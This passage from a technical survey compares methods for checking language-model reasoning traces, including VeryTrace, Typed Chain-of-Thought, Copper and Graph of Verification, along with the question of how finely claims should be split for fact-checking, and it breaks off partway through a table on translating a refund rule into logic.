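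A DEDUCE step uses one of four schemas. Modus ponens goes from "if A then B" and A to B. Conjunction combines two claims into one. Transitivity goes from x = y and y = z to x = z. Direct deduction requires only that the conclusion follow directly from the premises. The paper's introduction also mentions case analysis, but it is missing from both the library and the translator's prompt, which describes the available schemas. Zhong and colleagues list it as future work.

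The whole procedure runs as follows:

1. A language model reads only the question and writes the context. It doesn't see the trace, because a translator that has read a trace may leave out a constraint that the trace breaks.
2. A second call reads the question, the context and the trace, and writes the steps.
3. A program checks that every step has the required fields and cites only earlier steps. It also tests the constraints against every state, except those that exist only in English, which go to a language model. The checks in the table follow.
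4. If anything fails, the reasoning model receives a report that names the step and the fault, and tries again, up to five times.

Sam's trace gave the cost of four pens as $14. VeryTrace would record the expression "cost = pens * price" with the claimed value 14. The program would then calculate 12 and report the mismatch. However, this check only compares a value with an expression. When a model turned Melanie's quarters into 250 pennies and added them to her coins, the sum was correct, so a COMPUTE step would pass. No audit checks whether the model should have done that sum, and the final audit assumes all earlier claims are valid.

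The prompt for the second stage also weakens the separation made in the first, because it tells the translator to add any further assumptions that the trace makes. If a trace assumes without reason that two children are the same age, the translator adds this to the list of things that hold throughout. An ASSUME step that uses the assumption will then be consistent with the context, because the context already contains it.

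### What VeryTrace improved

Zhong and colleagues used three tests. AIME 2025 is a school mathematics competition with 30 problems. LLM-BabyBench asks for a route that takes a robot across a grid to its target, with 100 tasks in each of three grid sizes. CLUTRR asks how two people in a story are related. The baselines were ordinary chain of thought, Natural Program, and Chain-of-Verification, in which a model writes questions to check its own answer. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved:

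| Test | Reasoning model | No checks | Chain-of-Verification | Natural Program | VeryTrace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | Llama 3.3 70B | 3.3 | 3.3 | 6.7 | 26.7 |
| AIME 2025 | Qwen3-Next Instruct | 53.3 | 73.3 | 73.3 | 80.0 |
| AIME 2025 | Qwen3-Next Thinking | 83.3 | 86.7 | 83.3 | 90.0 |
| LLM-BabyBench | Llama 3.3 70B | 8.7 | 13.7 | 11.0 | 36.3 |
| LLM-BabyBench | Qwen3-Next Instruct | 40.0 | 50.0 | 45.0 | 78.0 |
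| LLM-BabyBench | Qwen3-Next Thinking | 60.3 | 70.0 | 68.3 | 89.3 |
| CLUTRR | Llama 3.3 70B | 36.7 | 44.0 | 40.7 | 61.7 |
| CLUTRR | Qwen3-Next Instruct | 27.0 | 32.7 | 41.0 | 48.7 |
| CLUTRR | Qwen3-Next Thinking | 36.0 | 70.3 | 58.3 | 70.0 |

The rows for Qwen3-Next Thinking are the fairest, because VeryTrace always uses that model for its translations and audits. When Llama is the reasoner, a much stronger model reads its work and points out its mistakes up to five times. This could explain most of Llama's rise from one AIME problem to eight. For Qwen3-Next Thinking, the rise on AIME was from 25 problems to 27, which could be chance. The rise on the robot tasks was far too large for that. On CLUTRR, VeryTrace did no better than Chain-of-Verification. (The paper gives the size of this test as 1,048 questions, but the percentages fit 300.)

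To find out what the mechanical checks contribute, Zhong and colleagues replaced them all with audits by a language model. The AIME score fell from 90.0% to 83.3%, the same as with no checks, though this is again a difference of two problems. On the robot tasks, the average fell only from 90.3% to 86.7%, compared with 60.3% for the model alone, so most of the gain on these tasks seems to come from writing out the state and the constraints, auditing each step, and trying again. The mechanical checks raised the score by 7 points on medium grids and 5 on large ones, where plans are longer, but lowered it by a point on small ones. Merging the two translation stages into one lowered the AIME score by one problem and the small-grid score from 94.7% to 88.4%, but raised the CLUTRR score very slightly.

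How much a program can check depends heavily on the subject. On AIME, programs handled 80.7% of the checks on computations but only 10.8% of those on constraints. On CLUTRR the figures were 2.8% and 0.8%, so a "verified" answer about family relationships rests almost entirely on a language model's judgement. VeryTrace also makes mistakes on grade-school word problems, where programs ought to do best. In a separate test on these problems, it accepted 9.7% of the faulty solutions and rejected 11.4% of the correct ones.

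### What direct deduction gives up

Zhong and colleagues describe direct deduction as a fallback for inferences that don't fit the other schemas. They don't report how often the translator uses it, but it's probably often, because the prompt recommends it for "straightforward logical conclusions" and three of the prompt's four worked examples of DEDUCE steps use it.

The same inference appears in the prompt under two schemas. A robot faces east and turns left, so it now faces north. Modus ponens requires the step to include the rule "if agent faces east and turns left then agent faces north". Direct deduction, the fallback, allows the step to include only the fact that turning left means turning counter-clockwise, and the reader must work out the rest. It makes the language as expressive as English, but the step no longer has to include the rule it relies on.

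When a trace containing direct deductions passes, the calculations that the program could check are correct, the references are in order, and the executable constraints hold. The direct deductions themselves have only been classified by a language model as following from their premises. Natural Program and PARC offer the same assurance.

The named schemas add less security than they seem to, because their parts are English sentences and a language model decides whether they fit. But they make some errors easier to see. Modus ponens, for example, requires a trace to state the rule it uses, which direct deduction does not. To conclude by modus ponens that John Paul II is a pope because he lives at the Vatican, the trace would have to include the rule "if he lives at the Vatican, he is a pope", which is visibly different from "every pope lives at the Vatican".

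A DEDUCE step can also change the state. In the robot example, one sets the direction to 3, the code for north. If the language model wrongly approves a turn, later COMPUTE steps will calculate correctly from the wrong direction and pass. A program-checked step may therefore be no more reliable than an audited step before it.

This is Levesque and Brachman's trade-off, made separately for each step instead of once for a whole language. It seems reasonable as long as readers know which steps are affected. Every DEDUCE step already names its schema, so VeryTrace could easily report the number of direct deductions with each verdict and mark the computations that depend on them.

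### Dana's argument in VeryTrace

Suppose the question supplies three facts: (1) if Dana opened the box, no refund was due; (2) if the clerk gave a refund, one was due; and (3) the clerk gave a refund. The trace then reads, "Suppose Dana opened it".

ASSUME steps are for premises from the context. The supposition isn't in the context, and the three facts rule it out, so a careful auditor would reject an ASSUME step that introduced it. If the translator adds the supposition to the list of assumptions instead, it holds throughout the trace, including in the conclusion that Dana did not open the box, because VeryTrace has no step that withdraws an assumption.

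The supposition therefore has to go inside the claims that depend on it:

| Step | Type | Claim | Premises | Schema |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | DEDUCE | A refund was due | Facts 2 and 3 | Modus ponens |
| 2 | DEDUCE | If Dana opened the box, a refund was both due and not due | Fact 1, step 1 | Direct |
| 3 | DEDUCE | Dana did not open the box | Step 2 | Direct |
| 4 | CONCLUDE | Dana did not open the box | Step 3 | |

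Steps 2 and 3 carry out the proof by contradiction, and both need the fallback. The version without a supposition needs it too, because the library also lacks modus tollens, the rule that infers "not A" from "if A then B" and "not B".

Suppositions cause another problem when they involve the state. A trace about a robot might say, "Suppose it goes straight through square (2, 3). That square is forbidden, so it has to go round." If the translator records the supposed move as a change of position, the program will reject the trace for putting the robot on a forbidden square, although the reasoning is correct. VeryTrace has a single sequence of states and requires the constraints to hold in all of them, so it cannot represent a situation as merely hypothetical.

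The remedy would be to borrow natural deduction's rules for opening and closing a supposition, and to give each supposition its own copy of the state. A program could then check, without interpreting the claims, that no later step cites a claim from inside a closed supposition. Case analysis needs the same mechanism, with one supposition for each case and a check that the cases cover every possibility.

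### Propositions as types

Programming languages offer another way to confine a supposition. A value's type says what kind of thing it is, such as a number or a piece of text, and a type checker rejects a program that tries to multiply two names. The Curry-Howard correspondence applies the same idea to logic. It treats a proposition as a type and a proof of the proposition as a program of that type:

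| Proposition | What a proof of it must be |
|---|---|
| If P then Q | A function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q |
| P and Q | A pair, with a proof of each |
| P or Q | A proof of one of them, with a label saying which |
| Every x has property P | A function that takes any x and returns a proof that it has P |
| Some x has property P | A particular x, with a proof that it has P |

To check a proof, a computer then only has to check types. Lean, which Safe uses for mathematical steps, works on this principle.

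Dana's argument becomes a short program. Logicians define "not D" as "D leads to a contradiction", written $D \to \bot$. Let $f$ be a proof of $O \to (D \to \bot)$, the rule about opened boxes. Let $g$ be a proof of $G \to D$, and $c$ a proof that the clerk gave a refund. The whole argument is

$$\lambda x.\; f(x)(g(c)) \;:\; O \to \bot$$

The symbol $\lambda x$ means "given any $x$", where $x$ is a supposed proof that Dana opened the box. Applying $f$ to $x$ gives a function that turns any proof that a refund was due into a contradiction, and $g(c)$ is such a proof. The whole function therefore has the type $O \to \bot$, which is "not O". The supposition is the function's input, so it holds only inside the function and is dropped where the function ends.

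*Typed Chain-of-Thought* (Perrier, 2025) applies the correspondence to reasoning traces, but with far fewer types, which cover numbers, tuples of numbers, and units such as "count" and "usd". GPT-5 writes its reasoning as a list of premises, operations and an answer, and a program checks the types and builds a graph of the valid operations. For a bush with 6 clusters of 20 raspberries and 67 loose ones, the operations are 6 × 20 = 120 and 120 + 67 = 187, and the unit throughout is "count".

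A trace can pass a relaxed or a strict set of conditions. Both require a path of typed steps from the premises to the answer. The relaxed set also requires at least 30% of the operations to have suitable inputs. The strict set raises this to 80%, and also requires 80% of the operations to have compatible units and the numbers to be consistent.

A pass guarantees much less than the theory might suggest. In the full correspondence, a type can specify exactly what a number is, such as "the amount Joseph spent in June", but in Perrier's system it can specify only that the number is an amount of dollars. In one of the paper's examples, Joseph spent $500 in May and $60 less in June. A trace that added the $60 would have the same types as one that subtracted it, so checking the types alone can't catch the mistake. The system can't express Dana's argument at all, because it has a rule for introducing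 a hypothesis but none for withdrawing it, and its "Therefore" rule accepts only a number.

The units also cause false alarms. In the Joseph example, the trace correctly computes 500 − 60 = 440 and a total of $940. The strict conditions reject it because GPT-5 labelled the 60 as a count. Perrier presents this as catching an invalid operation, but only the label was wrong. The system also forbids division by dollars, so it would reject a correct calculation of how many $3 pens Sam can buy for $12.

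Perrier tested the system on 199 grade-school problems, sampling each three times. The system answered 69.8% correctly under the relaxed conditions and 54.3% under the strict ones, compared with 19.6% for GPT-5 when it gave only an answer. The comparison with this baseline mostly shows that reasoning helps. With ordinary chain of thought, the older GPT-4o scored 94.5% on the same collection of problems in Ranaldi and colleagues' tests. The system's totals are low mainly because it declined to answer when no sample passed. By the published figures, it answered 140 questions under the relaxed conditions, about 139 of them correctly, and 112 under the strict ones, about 108 of them correctly. A pass was good evidence of a right answer, but the strict conditions mainly reduced the number of answers.

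Perrier reports 87.2% accuracy for individual samples that passed the relaxed conditions and 40.9% for the rest. These figures cover 1,200 samples, but three samples for each of 199 questions makes 597, so it isn't clear where the others came from.

### Copper and the probability of a step

Neither system can record that a step is only probably right. Copper, a programming language from 2026, is designed to do so. In *CoTs as Tractable Probabilistic Programs*, Richardson, Feng and colleagues turn each step into a variable that is true with a certain probability. Dependencies become "if" statements, and the program returns an answer or an error. Copper then calculates the exact probability of each outcome, whereas ARES estimates its scores by sampling.

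Their main example asks whether the members of the rock band The Police could make lawful arrests. The trace says that they were musicians (0.86), that only law enforcement officers perform lawful arrests (0.96), and that the answer is therefore no (0.53). The program returns "no" if all three steps hold, which has a probability of

$$0.86 \times 0.96 \times 0.53 \approx 0.44$$

Copper can also calculate how sensitive this result is to each step's probability. Here the result is most sensitive to the third step, so a person with time to check only one step might choose that one.

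The calculation is exact, but the inputs measure the wrong thing. Each number is the probability that the language model would write that step, given the preceding text. Richardson and colleagues prove that, with these inputs, the result for a single chain is the probability that the model would write the whole trace, not the probability that the answer is right. The second step gets 0.96 although it is false wherever the law allows citizen's arrests. Copper can instead use the model's stated confidence in each step, which gives 0.504, but that result is only as reliable as those estimates. ARES at least checks whether the premises support a claim.

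Multiplying probabilities also penalises long arguments. In another example, a model argues in three steps that a sea kayak won't fit in a normal car, and in two steps that it will. The three steps have the higher average probability, but their product is 0.79, compared with 0.85 for the other two. Richardson and colleagues say that exact inference therefore favours "yes". The two products support this, but the program they print tries "no" first and returns "yes" only if that fails, so it would give "no" a probability of 0.79 and "yes" about 0.18. They offer alternatives to multiplication, such as averaging the steps' log-odds. Their experiments are still in progress, and they give no accuracy figures on any standard test.

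Copper has a natural way to represent a supposition without asserting it. "Dana opened the box" can be a variable with a probability of one half, and so can "a refund was due". Copper's "observe" statement restricts a program to situations where a condition holds. If the program observes that the two can't both be true and that a refund was due, the probability that Dana opened the box becomes zero. But Copper takes both observations as given, so someone still has to check that they follow from the story.

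## How finely to split

Every method so far needs a rule for where one unit ends and the next begins. Some researchers want the smallest possible units, because small claims are easy to judge and errors in them are easy to locate. Others fit the unit to the material, so that one unit might be a single sum and another a whole paragraph of explanation. The evidence mostly favours the second approach, although much of it comes from fact-checking, where nobody has to judge whether one claim follows from another.

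### Is there a smallest claim?

In the *Tractatus Logico-Philosophicus* (1921), Ludwig Wittgenstein claimed that all meaningful statements are combinations of elementary propositions, which contain no smaller statements. He never gave an example of an elementary proposition, but he required them to be independent, meaning that none can contradict or follow from another.

Units like these would suit a checker well, because a judge could decide whether each one is true without considering the rest, and a list of them could never be inconsistent.

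Colours caused a problem because a spot that is red all over can't also be green all over. "The spot is red" and "The spot is green" don't seem to contain smaller statements, but they exclude each other, so they aren't independent. Wittgenstein concluded in the *Tractatus* that statements about colour must have a deeper analysis, perhaps in terms of particles. Frank Ramsey objected in a 1923 review that this only moves the problem to the properties of space and matter. For example, a particle can't be in two places at once.

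Wittgenstein tried another analysis in his 1929 paper *Some Remarks on Logical Form*. Suppose "two degrees of brightness" means "one degree and one degree". If both halves are the same statement, saying it twice adds nothing. If they are different statements, then something with only one degree of brightness must have one or the other, and there is no way to say which. He decided that statements of degree can't be analysed further, and gave up the requirement of independence.

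Prices and ages behave like colours. "The pens cost 12 dollars" excludes "The pens cost 14 dollars", though neither contains "not" or "and". Splitting them into "at least 1 dollar", "at least 2 dollars" and so on doesn't produce independent parts, because "at least 12" entails "at least 11". Binary digits are sometimes independent. If a price is a whole number of dollars from 0 to 15, it can be written as four binary digits, and every combination is possible. But "The third binary digit of the price is 0" is no easier to check than "The pens cost 12 dollars".

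A solver such as Z3 can derive that a price isn't both 12 and 14. But if a translator gives "red" and "green" separate symbols, the solver will treat "the spot is red" and "the spot is green" as consistent unless someone adds a rule that a spot can't be both.

Independence is also the wrong requirement for the claims in an argument, since the premises of a valid argument entail its conclusion. What counts as a single inference, and so as the smallest one, depends on which rules are available. With modus tollens, which VeryTrace lacks, Dana's argument gets from "A refund was due" to its conclusion in one step. Without it, the same inference requires making a supposition, deriving a contradiction and withdrawing the supposition.

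### What researchers count as one unit

In practice, researchers choose a smallest unit to suit their purpose. Lu, Ziems and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification*, work on fact-checking, so they count facts. Their basic unit conveys "a single nontrivial fact", and they measure a claim's size as

$$\text{atomicity} = \log_2(\text{number of such facts})$$

A claim with one fact has atomicity 0, and a claim with four has atomicity 2. Despite the name, a higher number means a less atomic claim. Fragments that are partly trivial get −1. For example, a sentence about a poetry collection called *The String* might yield the fragment "String exists".

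The word "nontrivial" prevents some bad splits. Lu and colleagues used a prompt with worked examples to produce the fragments at −1. One example splits "Bateman has directed two short films" into "Bateman had directed films", "There are two films" and "Films are short". The prompt forbids any loss or gain of information, but the last fragment is a claim about films in general.

*Graph of Verification* treats a single arithmetic operation as atomic. Yuan, He and colleagues (2026) use larger units in *Graph-Based Chain-of-Thought Pruning for Reducing Redundant Reflections in Reasoning LLMs*. They want to shorten traces by removing repeated self-checks, so they need units that show what each part of a trace contributes. Their prompt rules out substitutions, simplifications and step-by-step calculations as separate units, and requires each unit to have a clear aim and a result that later reasoning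 can use. Their traces average 6,468 tokens and 27.8 units, or about one unit for every 230 tokens. Annotators who checked a sample of the units judged about 85% to be single steps.

Take the sentence "Four pens at 3 dollars cost 12 dollars, so Sam gets 8 dollars back from his 20." The three definitions would probably split it like this:

| Definition | Smallest unit | Resulting units |
|---|---|---|
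| *Graph of Verification* | One arithmetic operation | 4 × 3 = 12; 20 − 12 = 8 |
| Lu and colleagues | One nontrivial fact | Four pens cost 12 dollars; Sam gets 8 dollars back |
| Yuan and colleagues | A result that later steps can use | Sam gets 8 dollars back |

Researchers with the same purpose also disagree about how finely to split. Lu and colleagues show how four fact-checking methods split two sentences about the tennis player Gabriela Sabatini into 2, 7, 8 and 11 claims. The method that produces 11 draws on Bertrand Russell's logical atomism. It turns the word "after" into a separate claim, "Sabatini's pursuit of other interests occurred after her retirement".

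An arithmetic operation can be too small to check by itself. In an example from *Graph of Verification*, Finley is in sixth place in a race and moves ahead two places. The trace calculates 6 + 2 = 8 and puts her in eighth. The sum is correct, but moving ahead should lower the number. A judge can catch this error only if it checks the sum with the sentence that explains its purpose.

Splitting removes a false premise in another of the paper's examples. Mario is buying snowshoes for six dogs, and the trace says that "since each pair of snowshoes is for one leg, Mario needs 24 pairs". In the paper's list of atomic claims, this sentence becomes "Need 24 pairs", which depends only on the number of legs. The list omits the mistaken premise that a pair is for one leg but keeps its result.

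### How false alarms add up

A false alarm occurs when a judge rejects a correct claim. Suppose this happens with probability $f$ for each claim, independently, and that a trace passes only if all its $n$ claims do. A correct trace then passes with probability

$$(1 - f)^n$$

With a 2% false-alarm rate, a judge passes 82% of correct traces with 10 claims but only 13% of those with 100. The last column below is for an average competition trace by QwQ-32B:

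| False alarms per claim | 10 claims | 100 claims | 456 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 82% | 13% | 0.01% |
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 1% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 63% |

The same formula shows when splitting pays. Suppose a judge wrongly rejects 10% of correct paragraphs, and someone splits each paragraph into ten claims. For the split version to pass at least as many correct paragraphs, the rate per claim must satisfy

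$$(1 - f)^{10} \ge 0.9, \quad \text{so} \quad f \le 1 - 0.9^{1/10} \approx 1.05\%$$

The judge therefore has to be nearly ten times less likely to raise a false alarm on a claim than on a paragraph. Otherwise, splitting is worthwhile only if it helps the judge catch more errors.

False alarms also make it harder to locate errors. Suppose the first wrong claim is the fiftieth, and the judge always flags a wrong claim when it reaches one. With a 2% false-alarm rate per claim, the judge gets through the first 49 claims without stopping only 37% of the time. The rest of the time, it correctly rejects the trace but flags a claim that is true.

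False alarms probably aren't independent in practice. A judge that misreads the definition of $x$ may reject every claim containing $x$, so its false alarms will cluster in a few traces and more of the others will have none. In the extreme case, a judge with a 2% false-alarm rate raises all its false alarms on the same 2% of traces and passes the other 98%, however long they are. Clustering makes the formula too pessimistic, but none of the papers below measures how much false alarms cluster.

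A checker with a dependency graph can also reduce $n$ without using larger units, by checking only the claims that the final answer depends on. This avoids false alarms from dropped attempts and side remarks. It works only if the graph is right, since a missing arrow could make the checker skip a claim that the answer depends on.

### Number triangles

*Graph of Verification*, which appeared at the AI conference AAAI in 2026, separates the size of the unit from the amount of earlier trace the judge is given, two choices that are easy to confuse. That amount can range from the direct premises alone to everything that has already passed. The paper's method, GoV, uses small units with few premises for tightly structured material, and whole paragraphs with full context for ordinary prose. It checks the units in order and stops at the first one that fails.

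The structured test uses number triangles. A triangle starts with a row of $N$ four-digit numbers. A program adds each neighbouring pair to make the next row until a single number remains, which takes $N(N-1)/2$ additions. About half of the 500 triangles of each size have one wrong digit in one sum. GoV shows the judge one sum at a time, while the alternative shows it the whole triangle.

Each score is the harmonic mean of the share of correct triangles that the judge passes and the share of faulty ones in which it finds the first error. The paper calls this F1, although F1 usually means the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

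| Judge | What it sees | N = 2 (1 sum) | N = 4 (6 sums) | N = 6 (15 sums) | N = 8 (28 sums) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Whole triangle | 82.3 | 89.5 | 72.8 | 51.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | One sum | 97.1 | 89.6 | 84.8 | 70.7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Whole triangle | 99.6 | 93.3 | 46.3 | 49.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | One sum | 98.7 | 97.9 | 98.1 | 98.1 |

For the larger model, splitting raised the score on the biggest triangles from 49.5 to 98.1. A judge that passes 98% of correct triangles with 28 sums can reject only about one correct sum in 1,400. Such a low error rate is possible because each sum is trivial and contains everything the judge needs. Since a calculator could check these sums, the test mainly shows that long inputs overload a judge.

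The column for $N = 2$ reveals a problem with the comparison. These triangles contain a single sum, so there is nothing to split, yet Qwen2.5-7B scored 82.3 one way and 97.1 the other. The gap probably comes from the prompts, since one asks for the position of the earliest wrong paragraph and the other only asks whether a calculation is correct. The prompts may also explain some of the difference on larger triangles.

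Splitting also makes the judge write much more. In *Graph of Verification*, Qwen2.5-32B wrote about 1.39 million tokens when it checked each sum in 500 triangles separately, 18 times the 77,000 it wrote when it checked whole triangles. The total cost was 9.5 times as high. Language models often do better when they write more before answering, so part of the benefit of splitting may come from the extra writing.

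### Paragraphs of mathematical prose

*Graph of Verification* (GoV) tests its method on ordinary prose using ProcessBench, a set of mathematical solutions in which people have marked the first wrong paragraph. GoV checks each paragraph using all the earlier ones as context, and its prompt to the judge states that the earlier ones are correct. This version has little graph structure, because each paragraph simply follows all the previous ones.

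The paper tested six models on three collections of problems. Checking by paragraph found more of the first errors in all 18 combinations, but it also rejected more correct solutions in ten of them. On the hardest collection, OlympiadBench, the results for four of the judges were:

| Judge | Correct solutions passed, whole trace | Correct solutions passed, by paragraph | First errors found, whole trace | First errors found, by paragraph |
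|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 46.0% | 74.9% | 25.4% | 30.1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 90.0% | 79.9% | 22.4% | 55.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 88.5% | 84.0% | 33.7% | 49.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 90.0% | 64.6% | 30.9% | 57.0% |

The weakest model improved on both measures. It had rejected more than half of the correct solutions when it read them whole, so it had a lot of room to improve. The other three found more errors but also raised more false alarms.

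Whether that price is worth paying depends on how many of the solutions are faulty, which the combined score doesn't take into account. Llama's F1 rose from 46.0 to 60.5. But if a mistake means either rejecting a correct solution or failing to find the first error in a faulty one, checking by paragraph makes fewer mistakes than reading the whole trace only when at least 49% of the solutions are faulty. If only one in five is, the share of mistakes rises from about 22% to 37%. Qwen2.5-32B does better, and with it splitting pays once about 24% of solutions are faulty. (The paper's text gives this model's F1 on OlympiadBench as 62.2. Its table has 65.2, which matches the two rates.)

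The paper also lists results for models trained to score individual steps, which show the effect of a high false-alarm rate. One of them, RLHFlow-PRM-Mistral-8B, found the first error in 99.0% of faulty grade-school solutions but passed only 33.8% of the correct ones. On OlympiadBench, it passed 8.2% of correct solutions. Its problems are harder as well as longer, so the drop isn't due to length alone.

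### Why the comparison with PARC doesn't settle the matter

*Graph of Verification* also compares GoV with PARC, which checks each step against only the premises that it needs:

| Judge | Problems | Whole trace | PARC | GoV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | GSM8K | 47.3 | 47.0 | 58.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH | 34.6 | 43.3 | 55.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | GSM8K | 59.8 | 70.0 | 78.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | MATH | 49.4 | 66.5 | 72.7 |
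| Qwen2.5-72B | GSM8K | 75.6 | 74.1 | 80.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | MATH | 60.7 | 66.5 | 75.2 |

GoV outperforms PARC in every comparison. But according to the paper, GoV both uses larger units and gives the judge more context, so we can't tell which of these made the difference. PARC's figures come from a public reply to reviewers because its code wasn't available, and the two methods may have used different prompts.

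The paper's explanation is that PARC's search for premises is fragile. That may be right for the small judges here, but earlier evidence suggests otherwise. Reference premises hardly changed GPT-4o's accuracy in PARC's own tests, and Natural Program's judge did better with less context. These experiments used different models and problems, so they don't refute the paper's explanation, but they make it less likely to be the full one.

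### Fitting the claim to the judge

The idea of fitting the unit to the judge comes from fact-checking. Lu and colleagues started with single facts from biographies that ChatGPT and PerplexityAI had written. They merged the facts in pairs, then merged the pairs, and so on up to claims with 16 facts. Then they measured how confident various judges were at each size. Confidence is the gap between the two probabilities that the judge gives:

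$$\text{Conf} = |P(\text{true}) - P(\text{false})|$$

When the models could consult passages from a database, Llama 3 8B was most confident about claims containing one fact, an instruction-trained Llama 7B about claims containing two, and a T5 model with 3 billion parameters about claims containing four. Without the passages, Llama 3 8B did best with four facts. These results suggest that the best size depends on which model is judging and what information it has, though all of these models are small by current standards.

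Merging also makes claims more likely to be false, since a merged claim counts as true only if all its parts are. This complicates the result because a judge that tends to answer "false" will be right more often about large claims, even if it is no better at judging them.

Lu and colleagues then built a system, dynamic decomposition, that learns when to split. A small network decides whether to split a claim in two. If so, a language model splits it, and the network repeats the decision for each new claim. The network's reward for a split is the judge's average confidence in the parts minus the judge's confidence in the original claim. The reward is based on confidence because nobody has labelled the new claims as true or false.

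For claims with two or four facts, the system raised the judge's confidence by an average of 0.07 over four existing methods, on a scale from 0 to 1. Confidence rose for claims from both PerplexityAI and ChatGPT. The paper's abstract also reports an average gain of 0.12 in accuracy, but the detailed results show that this applies only to the PerplexityAI claims. Lu and colleagues describe the improvement on ChatGPT claims as negligible, though averaging their published scores in the same way gives a fall in accuracy of about 0.11.

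They acknowledge that a network with this reward can learn to raise confidence without improving accuracy, and they attribute this to the judge, which had trouble with ChatGPT's vaguer claims. Some of the gains on PerplexityAI's claims also start from very low scores. On the claims with four facts, five combinations of an existing method and a judge scored exactly 0.392, which suggests that the judge gave every claim the same answer. Always giving the opposite answer would have scored 0.608, and dynamic decomposition beat that in only one of its three settings.

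*Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* tries to correct the system's tendency to split too little. Its own method, DAD, trains the splitter itself and rewards it for the quality of the claims as well as for the judge's verdicts. The table gives averages over six sets of test data:

| Method | Claims per input | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| FActScore (a prompt for atomic facts) | 22.9 | 65.5 |
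| VeriScore (a prompt for checkable claims) | 8.3 | 69.8 |
| DAD | 8.1 | 71.8 |
| Dynamic decomposition | 1.7 | 65.9 |

The two extremes did worst, but dynamic decomposition ran with a different judge, so its score isn't directly comparable. FActScore is a fairer example of splitting too much. It scores low partly because its claims overlap and some are trivial, such as "12 Feb. 2025 is a date", and each extra claim adds another chance of a false alarm.

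The results on BingChat, a set of long answers from Microsoft's Copilot, show the opposite risk. With dynamic decomposition, which produced fewer than two claims per answer, the judge accepted 94% of the supported answers but caught only 8% of the unsupported ones. With DAD, which produced about 31 claims per answer, it accepted 61% of the supported answers and caught 50% of the unsupported ones. Most of the unsupported answers probably contained many true statements, and a judge that reads such an answer in one or two large pieces can easily miss the false ones.

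A claim size that suits one kind of material may also work less well on another. DAD trained a splitter using only the judge's verdicts and a check on the splitter's output format, and the splitter learned to make fewer claims. Its F1 rose from 67.5 to 72.7 on biographies like those in its training data, but fell from 68.6 to 64.9 on general-knowledge questions.

### Giving each part its own evidence

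Splitting a claim creates another task, which is to find the right evidence for each part. Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, tested how much this matters. They took 399 rumours that had spread on Twitter during breaking news and split them into 1,169 parts. Annotators then judged each part and marked the sentences in news articles that supported their verdict. The language model Qwen3-14B had to decide whether the original rumour was true:

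| What the model saw | F1 |
|---|---|
| The whole rumour and all the evidence | 0.564 |
| The parts, all the evidence repeated for each, and the correct verdicts | 0.587 |
| The parts, each with its own evidence, and the correct verdicts | 0.627 |
| The parts, all the evidence repeated for each, no verdicts | 0.581 |
| The parts, each with its own evidence, no verdicts | 0.549 |

The best result used evidence matched to each part, but the model was also given the correct verdict on every part. Without the verdicts, the model did slightly worse with matched evidence than with the unsplit rumour. In a real system, the verdicts have to come from a judge that makes mistakes. On a smaller test set, where Qwen3-14B supplied the verdicts itself, the score was 0.596 with matched evidence and 0.434 with repeated evidence.

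Even when given the correct verdicts on the parts, the model scored only 0.627. If a rumour were true exactly when all its parts were, a model given those verdicts would hardly need the evidence. So either the model combined the verdicts badly or the verdicts on the parts didn't determine the verdict on the whole. Splitting the rumour more finely wouldn't solve either problem.

Akhter and colleagues also tried two other collections, which had no evidence or verdicts for individual parts. On one, which covered many subjects, splitting the claims and repeating the evidence lowered F1 from 0.755 to 0.688. On the other, a small set of claims about COVID-19, the change was too small to mean much.

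*Decomposition Dilemmas* (Qisheng Hu, Quanyu Long and Wenya Wang, 2024) describes this trade-off in a study of why splitting helped in some fact-checking experiments and hurt in others. Splitting makes individual claims easier to judge but introduces errors, and weaker judges benefit from it more than stronger ones. The later study adds human-marked evidence, so the effect of matching can be tested without the mistakes of an automatic search.

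### Splitting an inference is different

The Lu, Akhter and Hu studies and the work on DAD concern factual claims. The judge compares each claim with outside evidence, and the whole is usually true only if every claim is true. ProcessBench and the tests of PARC and Natural Program concern inferences, so the judge decides whether a step follows from earlier ones. Number triangles test only calculation.

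Splitting a factual claim usually adds nothing to it. "Sabatini pursued fashion and fragrance design" already contains the claim about fashion and the claim about fragrance. But splitting an inference often requires a statement that isn't in the trace. Suppose a trace contains "$2x + 6 = 14$, so $x = 4$". To split this into two steps, the checker must add "$2x = 8$". That is harmless here, but in a harder case the checker may have to work out the missing part of the argument itself, and it will then be checking its own reasoning as well as the model's. The way the model wrote its trace therefore limits how finely a checker can split it without adding to it.

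The calculation about false alarms applies to both kinds of claim, since it doesn't depend on what the judge is looking for. The finding that judges work best with claims of certain sizes may not carry over to reasoning steps. A judge of facts may work better with larger claims because they contain more names and dates to search for, which wouldn't help it decide whether a conclusion follows. Matching evidence to claims closely resembles matching premises to steps, but the results on premises are mixed, as the comparison with PARC showed.

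One experiment could separate most of these effects. People would mark the naturally occurring errors in a set of traces, divide the traces into units of several sizes, and mark the premises of each unit. A single judge, with the same wording in every prompt, would then check single claims, paragraphs and whole traces. It would check each claim and paragraph twice, once with only its marked premises and once with everything before it.

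Each condition should also have the same token budget. For example, the judge could vote on a whole paragraph several times for each pass it makes through the paragraph's claims one by one. If small units then lost their advantage, that advantage would have come from the extra writing. If PARC's disadvantage disappeared when people supplied the premises, its automatic search would have been at fault, as *Graph of Verification* maintains. The results should report false alarms and missed errors separately for each unit size, and show how much the false alarms cluster within traces. Readers with a different mix of correct and faulty traces could then work out which size suits them best.

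## How much meaning survives translation into logic

In Dana's argument, the word "unless" decides whether the reasoning is valid. The shop's rule is that a refund is due within 30 days unless the box was opened. As before, $O$ stands for "Dana opened the box", $D$ for "a refund was due" and $G$ for "the clerk gave Dana a refund". The other premises are $G \to D$ and $G$, and the conclusion is $\neg O$. The rule has at least three readings:

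| Reading of the rule | Formula | Dana's argument |
|---|---|---|
| Opening the box cancels the refund | $O \to \neg D$ | Valid |
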